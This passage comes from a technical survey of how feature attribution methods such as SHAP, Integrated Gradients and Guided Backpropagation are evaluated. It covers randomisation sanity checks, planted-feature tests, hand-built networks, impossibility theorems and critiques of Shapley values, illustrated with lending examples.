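Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to change the sentiment. When they added a phrase such as "it was wonderful", SHAP usually gave larger scores to the signals that had changed than to others. When they deleted the only emotional word, SHAP did little better than chance at scoring the changed signals higher. They suggest that a deletion changes many signals, each by too little to detect.

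For the neural-network classifier, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but at most at 0.28 with the size of the steering effects. Attribution methods that share assumptions can agree and still give the wrong answer to a user's question, so agreement between them is no substitute for testing their effects.

### Choosing a test for a purpose

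If the tests disagree, it is tempting to look for the most accurate one. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this search is usually misguided, because the tests measure different things. They describe each test as three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs to compare with the original.
- **Assessment:** which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation:** how to combine the results into one number.

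Comprehensiveness and deletion both give a better score when removing features lowers the output more, but comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, while deletion uses one for each number of features removed. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in the output. The related correlation measure tests only whether larger predicted changes go with larger actual ones.

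Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight tests in this form. Some check whether the scores predict changes in the output. Others check whether disturbing the selected features changes the output, or whether the selected features are enough to preserve it. ROAR doesn't fit this form because it changes the model as well as the input.

They argue that the tests disagree because an explanation doesn't fully specify its claim. A list of two features could mean that the prediction depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. An explanation is faithful if its claim is true of the model, but someone has to decide what the claim is, and the explanation's purpose can help them decide.

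Their case study is the notice that a lender in the United States must send to a rejected applicant. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The rules don't require a particular method for choosing the reasons, and the lender doesn't have to explain how each one affected the decision.

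The notices have two main purposes. They discourage discrimination, because a lender that must give its real reasons will find it harder to hide an unlawful one. They also help applicants see where they fell short, so they can improve their application or correct an error in their records.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons given in a notice. It groups related features into factors, such as several measures of credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and reports those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices of a fixed length, this procedure is equivalent to choosing the notice that does best on a particular faithfulness test. They could then ask whether the purpose of the notices justifies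 that test.

The reference profile should fairly clearly be someone the lender would approve, because the purpose is to tell applicants why they were refused rather than approved. Someone who only just qualified is more useful than someone with excellent finances, because the applicant needs to know what fell short of the standard. One of the example methods in the official interpretation also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

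The purpose gives less guidance when factors interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high utilisation, meaning that they use a large share of their available credit. Together these two factors add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything by itself. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are. The Shapley values are therefore 2 each for history and utilisation, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries.

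However, correcting the utilisation alone would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the utilisation figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. We can compare possible notices by correcting the factors they name, which tests comprehensiveness, or by correcting all the other factors, which tests sufficiency.

| Factors named | Total Shapley value | Fall in risk if we correct them | Added risk if we correct all the others |
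|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed payments and inquiries** | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| **Missed payments and utilisation** | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| **History and utilisation** | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A notice naming missed payments and inquiries scores highest on sufficiency, in agreement with the Shapley values, because those two account for the most risk by themselves. The highest score on comprehensiveness goes to a notice naming missed payments and either utilisation or history, since correcting either pair would help the applicant most. Comprehensiveness is the more suitable test if the notice is mainly meant to help people improve their applications or find errors.

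Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss factors that matter. Suppose the lender adds a penalty if an applicant has either a short history or high utilisation, and this applicant has both. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues therefore treat the applicant's interest in correcting errors as a reason to question the Shapley ranking, but not as a complete rule for replacing it. Testing whole notices would at least reveal this penalty, because correcting both factors together removes it.

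## Testing attributions on models whose dependence is known

Tests that change the input can disagree, and nobody knows which features a correct attribution should include for an ordinary network. Researchers have therefore also tested attribution methods on networks where they know at least part of the correct attribution. They can erase what a network has learned, add a feature that an accurate network has to use, or set every weight by hand. The first test shows only whether the scores depend on what the network learned, while a hand-built network can give researchers a correct score for every pixel.

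### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that scores meant to explain a network should change when the network does. They proposed two tests:

- **Parameter randomisation:** replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compare the scores before and after.
- **Label randomisation:** shuffle the training labels, train another network of the same design on them, and compare its scores with the original network's.

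A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise them. The researchers' networks learned over 95% of these labels but did no better than guessing on new images. If an attribution map of a medical scan stays the same when the network is trained on random diagnoses, the map can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

The researchers compared maps using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels, and visual similarity measures such as SSIM, which compares small patches. Attribution maps compared with random noise scored within 0.005 of zero on every measure, so a clearly higher score means that two maps have something in common.

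Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM scores regions of an image by the activity of the last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, both failed. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. On an X-ray used for predicting children's ages, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and a random one.

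Guided Backpropagation computes gradients but sets negative values to zero whenever the backward pass reaches a ReLU. In the small XOR network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, the gradient with respect to each input at (1, 1) is 1 − 2 = −1. Guided Backpropagation drops the −2, so $a$ and $b$ both score 1. If we change the weight of −2 to −1, the network computes OR instead of XOR. The gradients at (1, 1) change from −1 to 0, but the Guided Backpropagation scores stay at 1.

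Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The bird was still visible in a map of a bird photograph after several layers had been randomised. Rank correlation remained high when the researchers ignored the scores' signs, but fell to about zero when they kept them. The shape survives because both methods multiply by the input. For example, gradient times input gives $b$ a score of zero at (1, 0) whatever the weights are. Most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are also zero, so the digit shows up in the map of any network. Even an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network, produced maps that closely resembled some of the attributions.

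The same method can do better on text. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) applied Integrated Gradients to BERT and randomised its layers. The median similarity to the original scores fell to about zero, whether or not they multiplied by the input. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers that represent it, and the researchers think the multiplier's effects mostly cancel in that sum. On images, leaving out the multiplier nearly halved the SSIM.

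### Objections to randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the failures may come from the choice of task. An image of a digit contains only one object, which a trained network uses and a random network may also mainly respond to. Their saliency maps can therefore look alike even if the method is sensitive to the network.

In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks:

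$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)\,\big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]$$

Here $S$ is the attribution map for image $x$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network.

They then designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image than a random network would. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, and trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, but only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

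These results show that Guided Backpropagation does depend on the network, though the evidence consists of example maps. It is also easier for a method to highlight the right object than to show how the network uses it. XOR and OR depend on the same two inputs, so a method could correctly highlight both inputs without distinguishing the functions. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that passing a randomisation test may mean little, since plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both pass when the task is suitable.

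Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that random noise gets an excellent score. One factor in the SSIM of two patches $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which makes the factor small. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they may pass partly for this reason.

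A faithful map should also stay partly the same when only the later layers are random. If the first layer of the ten-feature XOR network ignores the eight noise features, the output can't depend on them, whatever the later weights are, so a correct method must give them zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also found that randomising one layer of ResNet-34, an image network with connections that bypass layers, left its class scores clearly correlated with the original ones. In their own test, they covered parts of images with blurred patches, and Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

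In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström et al. (2023) proposed two revisions that they found more reliable. One uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise. The other randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes. This avoids similarity measures, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) describes as biased.

The similarity measure can still determine the result. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and tested SplitLRP, a method related to LRP. The maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a whole network that produces its own attribution maps. The maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, barely more than the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two fairly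 even maps with no negative scores. For instance, the scores (1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 although they rank the features in opposite orders.

A correct map of a random network can be uniform rather than noisy. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and KernelSHAP gave every part of an image the same score once ResNet-50 was fully randomized, because hiding parts of the image no longer affected the output.

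### Planting a feature that the network must use

Randomisation tests don't show whether the scores for a trained network are right. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested this by changing the training data. They give the example of a network that detects cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. If the centre stamps its images with the time, the network may learn to rely on the stamp. To make sure that a network uses such a mark, they follow these steps:

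1. Keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original images can now have an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1 - r)$.
2. Alter the images according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive one.
3. Train a network and measure its accuracy on new images. If it clearly exceeds the limit, the network must be using the watermark.

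With $r = 0.5$, only the watermark predicts the label, so nearly all the attribution should fall where the watermark is or would be. This applies to unmarked images too, because a network can treat a missing watermark as evidence.

Flipping the labels matters because a network might otherwise be accurate without using the planted feature. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier test in which the backgrounds of dog and bird images always matched the animals. They found that a network could be accurate using either the animals or the backgrounds, so scores that highlighted the animals were not necessarily wrong.

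For their own test, they trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species after blurring images, adding watermarks or noise, or changing the brightness or hue. They examined the 70% of networks with accuracy above 95%. None of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all of its attribution in the altered area. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% in an area that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would have put 40%. On these averages, a pixel inside the area got about three times as much attribution as one outside. Small scores across the rest of the image add up, so 69% doesn't mean that the highest-scoring pixels were often wrong.

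SHAP also detected conspicuous watermarks better than faint ones, although people need more help to find the faint ones. As the networks became more accurate during training, they must have relied more on the planted features. SHAP's scores for watermarks rose as well, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other methods and alterations.

If $r$ is above 0.5, the original image also helps predict the label, so the network may use both the image and the alteration. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the network's accuracy between the altered area and the rest. Suppose $r = 0.7$ and the network is always right. Its accuracy is 0.5 with neither part, 1 with the altered area, and at most 0.7 with only the rest. The altered area raises accuracy by 0.5 if it is added first and by at least 0.3 if it is added second. The average is at least 0.4, or 80% of the total gain of 0.5. In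 general, the altered area's share is at least $1.5 - r$. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell clearly as $r$ rose, but its scores for the other alterations did not.

### Attention and rationales

Zhou and colleagues used beer reviews to test *attention* weights, which some researchers had read as attribution scores. They labelled the reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every "a", "an" or "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network predicted the labels correctly over 97% of the time, so it must have relied on these articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. The network's earlier layers mix information from different words, so attention to "beer" may have passed on information about the article before it. Someone who read the weights as attribution scores would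 still conclude that the articles hardly mattered.

They also tested *rationale* models, in which one component selects some words and another classifies the review from those words alone. Most of these models selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder test, the articles in only one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were irrelevant. The models still selected almost nothing but articles, but they often included irrelevant ones and missed some that mattered, especially when the selector was trained with reinforcement learning. Even when a classifier receives only the selected words, then, it doesn't necessarily use all of them.

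### Accurate networks that ignore planted features

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *AttributionLab* that an accurate network may also use only some of the planted features. They trained a network on two images, one for each class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly.

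The researchers then showed the model the central and edge objects separately. It was right every time with the edge objects and half the time with the central ones, which is no better than guessing. An attribution method that gave the central objects no credit would therefore be correct, but a test that required every planted object to score highly would count this as an error.

Two training images can't show how often this happens, but one such network proves that perfect accuracy doesn't reveal which features a network uses. Zhang and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues' work among the tests with this weakness. The objection only partly applies there, because flipping the labels guarantees that an accurate network uses something in the altered area. Attribution outside that area is still an error, but we can't tell how the scores inside it should be distributed.

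### Building the network by hand

To fix the correct scores, Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights themselves. Their main network looks at an image with patches of four colours and finds the most common one. It must first recognise whole numbers between 0 and 255, which represent the amounts of red, green and blue in a pixel. ReLUs can test whether $x$ is greater than $i$:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

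This is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. The network detects the number $N$ by combining two such tests:

$$I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

To detect 5, for example, it subtracts "greater than 5" from "greater than 4", which gives 1 for 5 but 0 for 4 and 6. A colour detector adds the results for red, green and blue and subtracts 2, so only a pixel that matches on all three gives 1. Later layers count the matching pixels of each colour and turn the counts into probabilities. Each pixel of the most common colour therefore makes the same positive contribution, each pixel of another patch colour contributes negatively, and the background contributes nothing.

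The researchers measured how much of the attribution fell on the correct pixels and how much of the correct attribution each method found, then combined the two in an $F_1$ score. A method passed if it scored at least 0.5.

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Integrated Gradients and occlusion** | with the true background colour as the baseline | with a black baseline |
| **LIME** | when a recent segmentation model, SAM, divided up the image | when an older algorithm, Felzenszwalb, did |
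| **DeepSHAP** | when the researchers ignored signs | when they checked positive or negative scores separately |
| **Grad-CAM** | on positive contributions, the only kind it shows | not applicable |

The background was a grey that looks almost black. The black baseline failed because the researchers had built the network to respond erratically to any colour it was not designed for, to imitate how a trained network behaves on out-of-distribution inputs.

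They also built a network that counts white pixels and returns the remainder after division by 30. LRP ranked first on this network. The table ranks the seven methods they tested on both networks, using $F_1$ scores for all contributing pixels on the white-pixel network and for positive contributions on the colour network.

| | White-pixel network | Colour network |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSHAP** | 1 | 4 |
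| **Integrated Gradients** | 2 | 6 |
| **Guided Backpropagation** | 3 | 2 |
| **Occlusion** | 4 | 5 |
| **Grad-CAM** | 5 | 7 |
| **Extremal perturbation** | 6 | 3 |
| **Information bottleneck (IBA)** | 7 | 1 |

Extremal perturbation searches for a small area of the input that preserves the output, and IBA adds noise inside the network to find the information the network needs. IBA went from last to first in the ranking, possibly because its training objective suits classification better than calculating a remainder. A ranking from a single hand-built network could therefore be seriously misleading.

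Researchers can also use known answers to check the removal tests used on ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight methods with three such tests and compared each ranking with the correct one. When the colour network ignored unfamiliar colours, the correlations were 0.42 for insertion, 0.61 for deletion and 0.81 for a test that removes random sets of pixels. When it responded erratically to them, the correlations fell to 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65. Eight methods are too few for precise correlations, but the fall in all three supports the concern that removal tests partly measure reactions to unfamiliar inputs.

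### Unit tests for attribution

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to a collection of small tests, each with a model that isolates one kind of behaviour. In one test, the weight of a feature such as salary depends on another feature, such as whether the client is old or young. In another, a value of zero matters, as when a heart rate of 0 shows that a patient's heart has stopped. Gradient times input always gives that feature a score of zero, because it multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. The tests also revealed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements attribution.

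One test includes features that add the same amount to every class's score before the network converts the scores to probabilities. These features change the scores but not the probabilities, so an explanation of a class's score should include them, while an explanation of its probability should give them no credit. Even with a hand-built network, the correct attribution depends on which output we want to explain.

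The collection provides correct scores for AND and OR but not for Boolean formulas in general, which include XOR. For general formulas, it measures infidelity by default. Even when every weight in an XOR network is known, the weights do not determine how to divide the credit between $a$ and $b$.

### Known answers for language models

Lee and colleagues also include a text test, in which a language model responds to a planted trigger and the attribution should fall on that trigger. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) instead trains language models on artificial data in which neither particular words nor their positions predict the class. If an attribution method still consistently favours certain words or positions, the preference probably comes from the method. But a model can pick up accidental preferences in training, so the test doesn't completely rule out the model as the source.

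Adding irrelevant features to a prompt is a less conclusive test of an attribution method when researchers don't control the model's training. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) adds irrelevant features, some random and some realistic, to programming prompts and checks whether FeatureSHAP, a method based on Shapley values, gives them low scores. But a feature that is irrelevant to the task may still affect what the model writes, and then a high score would be correct.

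Arras and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they used a grammar parser to mark the words that should matter in ordinary sentences. They found that the quality of the explanations differed between families of language models, but they did not find out why. The methods might work better on some families, or some families might rely more on the marked words.

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by compiling a known program into a transformer. *Tracr* (2023) does this with programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations process each word separately, while others combine information from several words, as attention heads do. The compiler sets the weights so that the transformer carries out the program. Because researchers know where the network stores each variable, they can test causal mappings of its internal states as well as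 attribution scores for its inputs.

### Do the results carry over to natural networks?

A method may succeed on artificial models and fail on natural ones. *Tracr* acknowledges that results for its compiled models may not generalise. The compiler gives each variable its own directions in the network's internal state, which makes the network unusually easy to interpret. A method might also fail only on the artificial model, because it depends on a property that trained networks have and compiled ones lack.

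One response is to make the artificial networks more realistic. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a collection of 86 RASP programs with transformers trained to match them under interchange interventions. The transformers' weights are meant to resemble those of ordinary trained networks more closely than Tracr's do, while the program each transformer carries out is still known.

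Zhang and colleagues use their tests only to reject methods. A single failure disproves the claim that a method is faithful on every network of some kind, but no number of successes proves it. A failure matters in practice if trained networks share its cause. Trained networks often react erratically to unfamiliar inputs, so the failure of Integrated Gradients with a slightly wrong baseline is a serious warning. Few trained classifiers change their answer whenever one white pixel is added, so IBA's last place on the remainder task is less worrying.

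Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method on a task close to the real one before relying on it. A hospital could plant a mark in copies of its own scans, flip some labels, train a network of the same design, and check whether the method finds the mark. If the method misses the mark, the hospital has little reason to trust it to find an unknown mark of the same kind. Success is encouraging only for similar marks, because the methods Zhou and colleagues tested detected some alterations better than others.

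## What attribution scores provably cannot reveal

Planted marks and hand-built networks can show that an attribution method fails on particular models, but a proof can rule out a whole way of using the scores. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied the use of Shapley values and Integrated Gradients to infer how a model behaves near an input. They proved that for rich classes of models, no rule for interpreting the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

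### One score for opposite behaviour

Take a model with a single feature, an input of 1 and a baseline of 0. By the completeness axiom, the feature's score must equal the prediction minus the baseline prediction, $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the function does in between. Compare $f(x) = x$ with a function that climbs to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls:

$$g(x) = 4x \ \text{ up to } x = 0.5, \qquad g(x) = 3 - 2x \ \text{ after that}$$

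| | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$f$** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| **$g$** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Someone who takes a score of 1 to mean that raising $x$ would raise the output is right about $f$ and wrong about $g$.

A score of zero can also mislead. The smooth XOR function produces one at (1, 1), even though its output depends on both inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that treated Shapley values close to zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

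### The general theorem

With several features, completeness fixes only the sum of their scores, so the theorem also needs a *linearity* axiom. This axiom says that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature must get the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both axioms.

The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **The baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood.** If we ask how the model behaves between 0.8 and 1.2, the baseline must include some values outside that range.
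- **The class of models is rich enough.** It must include functions that behave in the ways we want to tell apart inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Large enough ReLU networks qualify, because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function.

We can then choose any behaviour near the input and any score, and build a model that has both. The model is a sum of single-feature functions, so the two axioms give feature $j$ the score

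$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)]$$

where $X_j$ follows the baseline distribution. The behaviour we chose fixes the first term. The second also depends on the function outside the neighbourhood, where we can tilt a straight line until the score comes out as we want. For example, suppose we want a function that equals $2 - x$ between 0.8 and 1.2, and so falls at 1, but has a score of 5. Its output at 1 is 1, so its output at the baseline must be −4. A straight line from −4 at $x = 0$ to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$ completes it.

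Now suppose someone uses the score to decide whether a model is rising or falling at the input. Their rule can be as complicated as they like, and can include chance. Its *specificity* is its lowest probability of answering "rising" for any rising model, and its *sensitivity* is its lowest probability of answering "falling" for any falling one. The construction provides a rising model and a falling model with the same score. The rule must answer "falling" with the same probability $p$ for both, so its specificity is at most $1 - p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$:

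$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

Tossing a coin and ignoring the score also gives a total of 1. The same argument covers any other pair of behaviours, such as changing and staying flat.

The scores can also fail often in very simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues considered functions of the form $ax^n - x$ at the input 1, with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, and found that the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of them. Their calculation requires the baseline values to average zero, a condition they don't list. Suppose $n$ is 2 and the squares of the baseline values average 0.75. The function rises at 1 if $a$ is above 0.5, but the score is positive only if $a$ is above 4. For the 31% of functions with $a$ in between, the score is negative although the function is rising.

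### Tests on eight datasets

To test whether trained networks cause similar problems, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables of data on wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone. The other three contained images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects.

They tested two uses of attribution. The first was *recourse*, which means finding a change that would help someone. This requires knowing whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. The second was finding *spurious features*, which a model should ignore but doesn't. This requires knowing whether the output is sensitive to a feature at all. To get the right answers, they made 20 copies of each input, moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and ran the network on the copies.

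SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

Part of the failure on recourse comes from the test's assumption that a high score means raising the feature would increase the output. If a model computes $2x$ and $x$ averages 0, SHAP gives an input of −1 a score of −2, although raising $x$ would increase the output. For linear models, dividing each score by the feature's difference from its average would correct this. The same problem may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum rather than its average. No input is then below the baseline, so the score has the same sign as the average slope.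 People do make the assumption that was tested, however, and the theorem also covers every other way of reading the scores.

### Querying the model directly

Finding the right answers in these experiments took only 20 runs of the network per feature. The SHAP estimate for one tabular input used 500 sampled subsets of features and 100 comparison inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend deciding on an exact question and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer that question. For example, it takes one run to check whether a loan applicant would be approved after paying off 5,000 of debt.

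Broader questions cost more. Suppose we want to know whether any combination of small changes to $p$ features would change the output by at least $\varepsilon$. We can try $n$ random combinations, with each feature moving by up to $\delta$, and answer "yes" if the output changes in any of them. This test never gives a false alarm. If the output can't change more than $L$ times as fast as the features, Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability of detecting a real effect as at least

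$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^p\right)^n$$

For ten features, with $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, they estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to have a 90% chance of detection.

The formula underestimates the number of runs needed if the effect occurs only at the edge of the permitted range. In the worst case, the effect occurs in one corner, and random combinations land there about 1,000 times less often. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per feature avoids this problem and will detect any effect of that size in 59,049 runs. But 20 features would need about 3.5 billion runs, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

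### Where the theorem doesn't apply

The theorem requires a rule to work for every model in the class, so a rule can fail because of a few strange functions and still be right about most trained networks. The experiments suggest that SHAP and Integrated Gradients often do badly on ordinary networks too, but these experiments cover only two uses.

Knowing more about the model can also make a score useful. In the one-feature example, suppose we know that the output never changes faster than $x$ does. A score of 1 then proves that the function rises steadily from 0 to 1, which rules out $g$. With a score of 0.5, the function could still be either rising or falling at the input.

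*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* generalises this idea. It calls an explanation informative if it can rule out some predictions on other inputs that the model's output alone did not rule out. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs on inputs that share at least one feature value with the one we are explaining. A deep enough tree can therefore have any outputs on any finite set of other inputs without changing the scores. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, however many there are. If we know a limit on the tree's depth, SHAP becomes informative. Being informative is a weak requirement, since an explanation can rule out some behaviour without answering the user's question.

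Plain gradients don't satisfy completeness, so the impossibility theorem doesn't cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a gradient correctly reveals whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. Their statement uses one size of change for all functions, but their proof lets the size depend on the function. The size must depend on the function because a function can be flat at the input and rise steeply just beyond it. Consistent with this, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* finds that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if the slopes are limited and can't change too quickly.

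### Scores that conflict with minimal sufficient sets

A second line of proof uses functions whose outputs are all known. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares exact Shapley values with abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of features sufficient to fix a prediction. It identifies functions in which irrelevant features, which belong to none of these sets, have higher scores than relevant ones.

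Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, give an example with only two features:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

We want to explain the output of 1 at (1, 1). Fixing $x_1 = 1$ guarantees this output, so $\{x_1\}$ is the only minimal sufficient set, and $x_2$ is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. It rises to 1 if we know only that $x_1 = 1$, and to 1.25 if we know only that $x_2 = 1$.

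| Order | $x_1$ adds | $x_2$ adds |
|---|---|---|
| **$x_1$, then $x_2$** | 0.25 | 0 |
| **$x_2$, then $x_1$** | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | 0 | 0.25 |

The feature $x_2$ receives all the attribution, although changing it would not affect the output here. The output can change only if $x_1$ does, but $x_1$ scores zero because its two contributions cancel.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Boolean functions with arbitrarily many variables can have this problem. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews later proofs that extend the result to continuous and differentiable models, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output.

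### Scores based on sufficiency

The same researchers keep Shapley's formula but change the value function:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the table above, $x_1$ now scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. In general, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. *The Explanation Game* (2025) points out that computing these scores requires only a way to decide whether a set of features is sufficient.

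The corrected scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. They also don't distinguish features that are needed together from features that can replace each other. For example, both XOR inputs score 0.5 at (1, 0), and so do the earlier applicant's high income and guarantor. This happens because a value function based on which sets of features could change the prediction always gives the same scores as one based on which sets are sufficient for it, as Létoffé and colleagues prove.

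The corrected scores can also be harder to compute. For some types of logical circuit, a fast algorithm finds ordinary Shapley values, but computing the corrected ones is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The nuSHAP tool therefore estimates them from a sample of feature orders. For complex models, it also checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A set of features passes this check by default if no other sampled input shares its fixed values.

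In their 2026 review, Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's feature rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of agreement from 0 to 1 that gives the most weight to the top few features. They report "essentially no correlation", but the average agreement ranged from 0 on handwritten digits to 0.84 on irises. Low agreement shows that the two scores measure different things, but it doesn't show which one a user needs. On the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average and SHAP took 281, though nuSHAP was slower on several small datasets.

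### Questions that the scores can answer

Whether a non-zero score for an irrelevant feature is a mistake depends on the question the score is meant to answer. Suppose a lender checks the guarantor's credit record if there is a guarantor, and the applicant's own record otherwise. The lender refuses an applicant with a good record because the guarantor has a bad one. This is one of Huang and Marques-Silva's Boolean functions in everyday terms. If every combination of the three features is equally likely, the Shapley values are −1/4 for having a guarantor, −3/8 for the guarantor's record and +1/8 for the applicant's own record, which the lender did not check.

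The applicant's record played no part in the refusal, so the +1/8 is misleading if the applicant wants to know what decided the case. But a good record makes approval more likely when we don't know whether there is a guarantor, and Shapley values include this effect. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that, according to earlier work on Shapley explanations, any feature with no influence on the prediction is guaranteed a score of zero. Their examples refute this claim if "influence" means belonging to a minimal sufficient set.

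Researchers often discard a feature if the average size of its SHAP scores over a dataset is small, but this can remove a feature the model depends on. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function on ring-shaped data in which a feature scores zero at every data point, although the output clearly depends on it. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values outside the ring, and the outputs there can cancel the feature's effect in the score.

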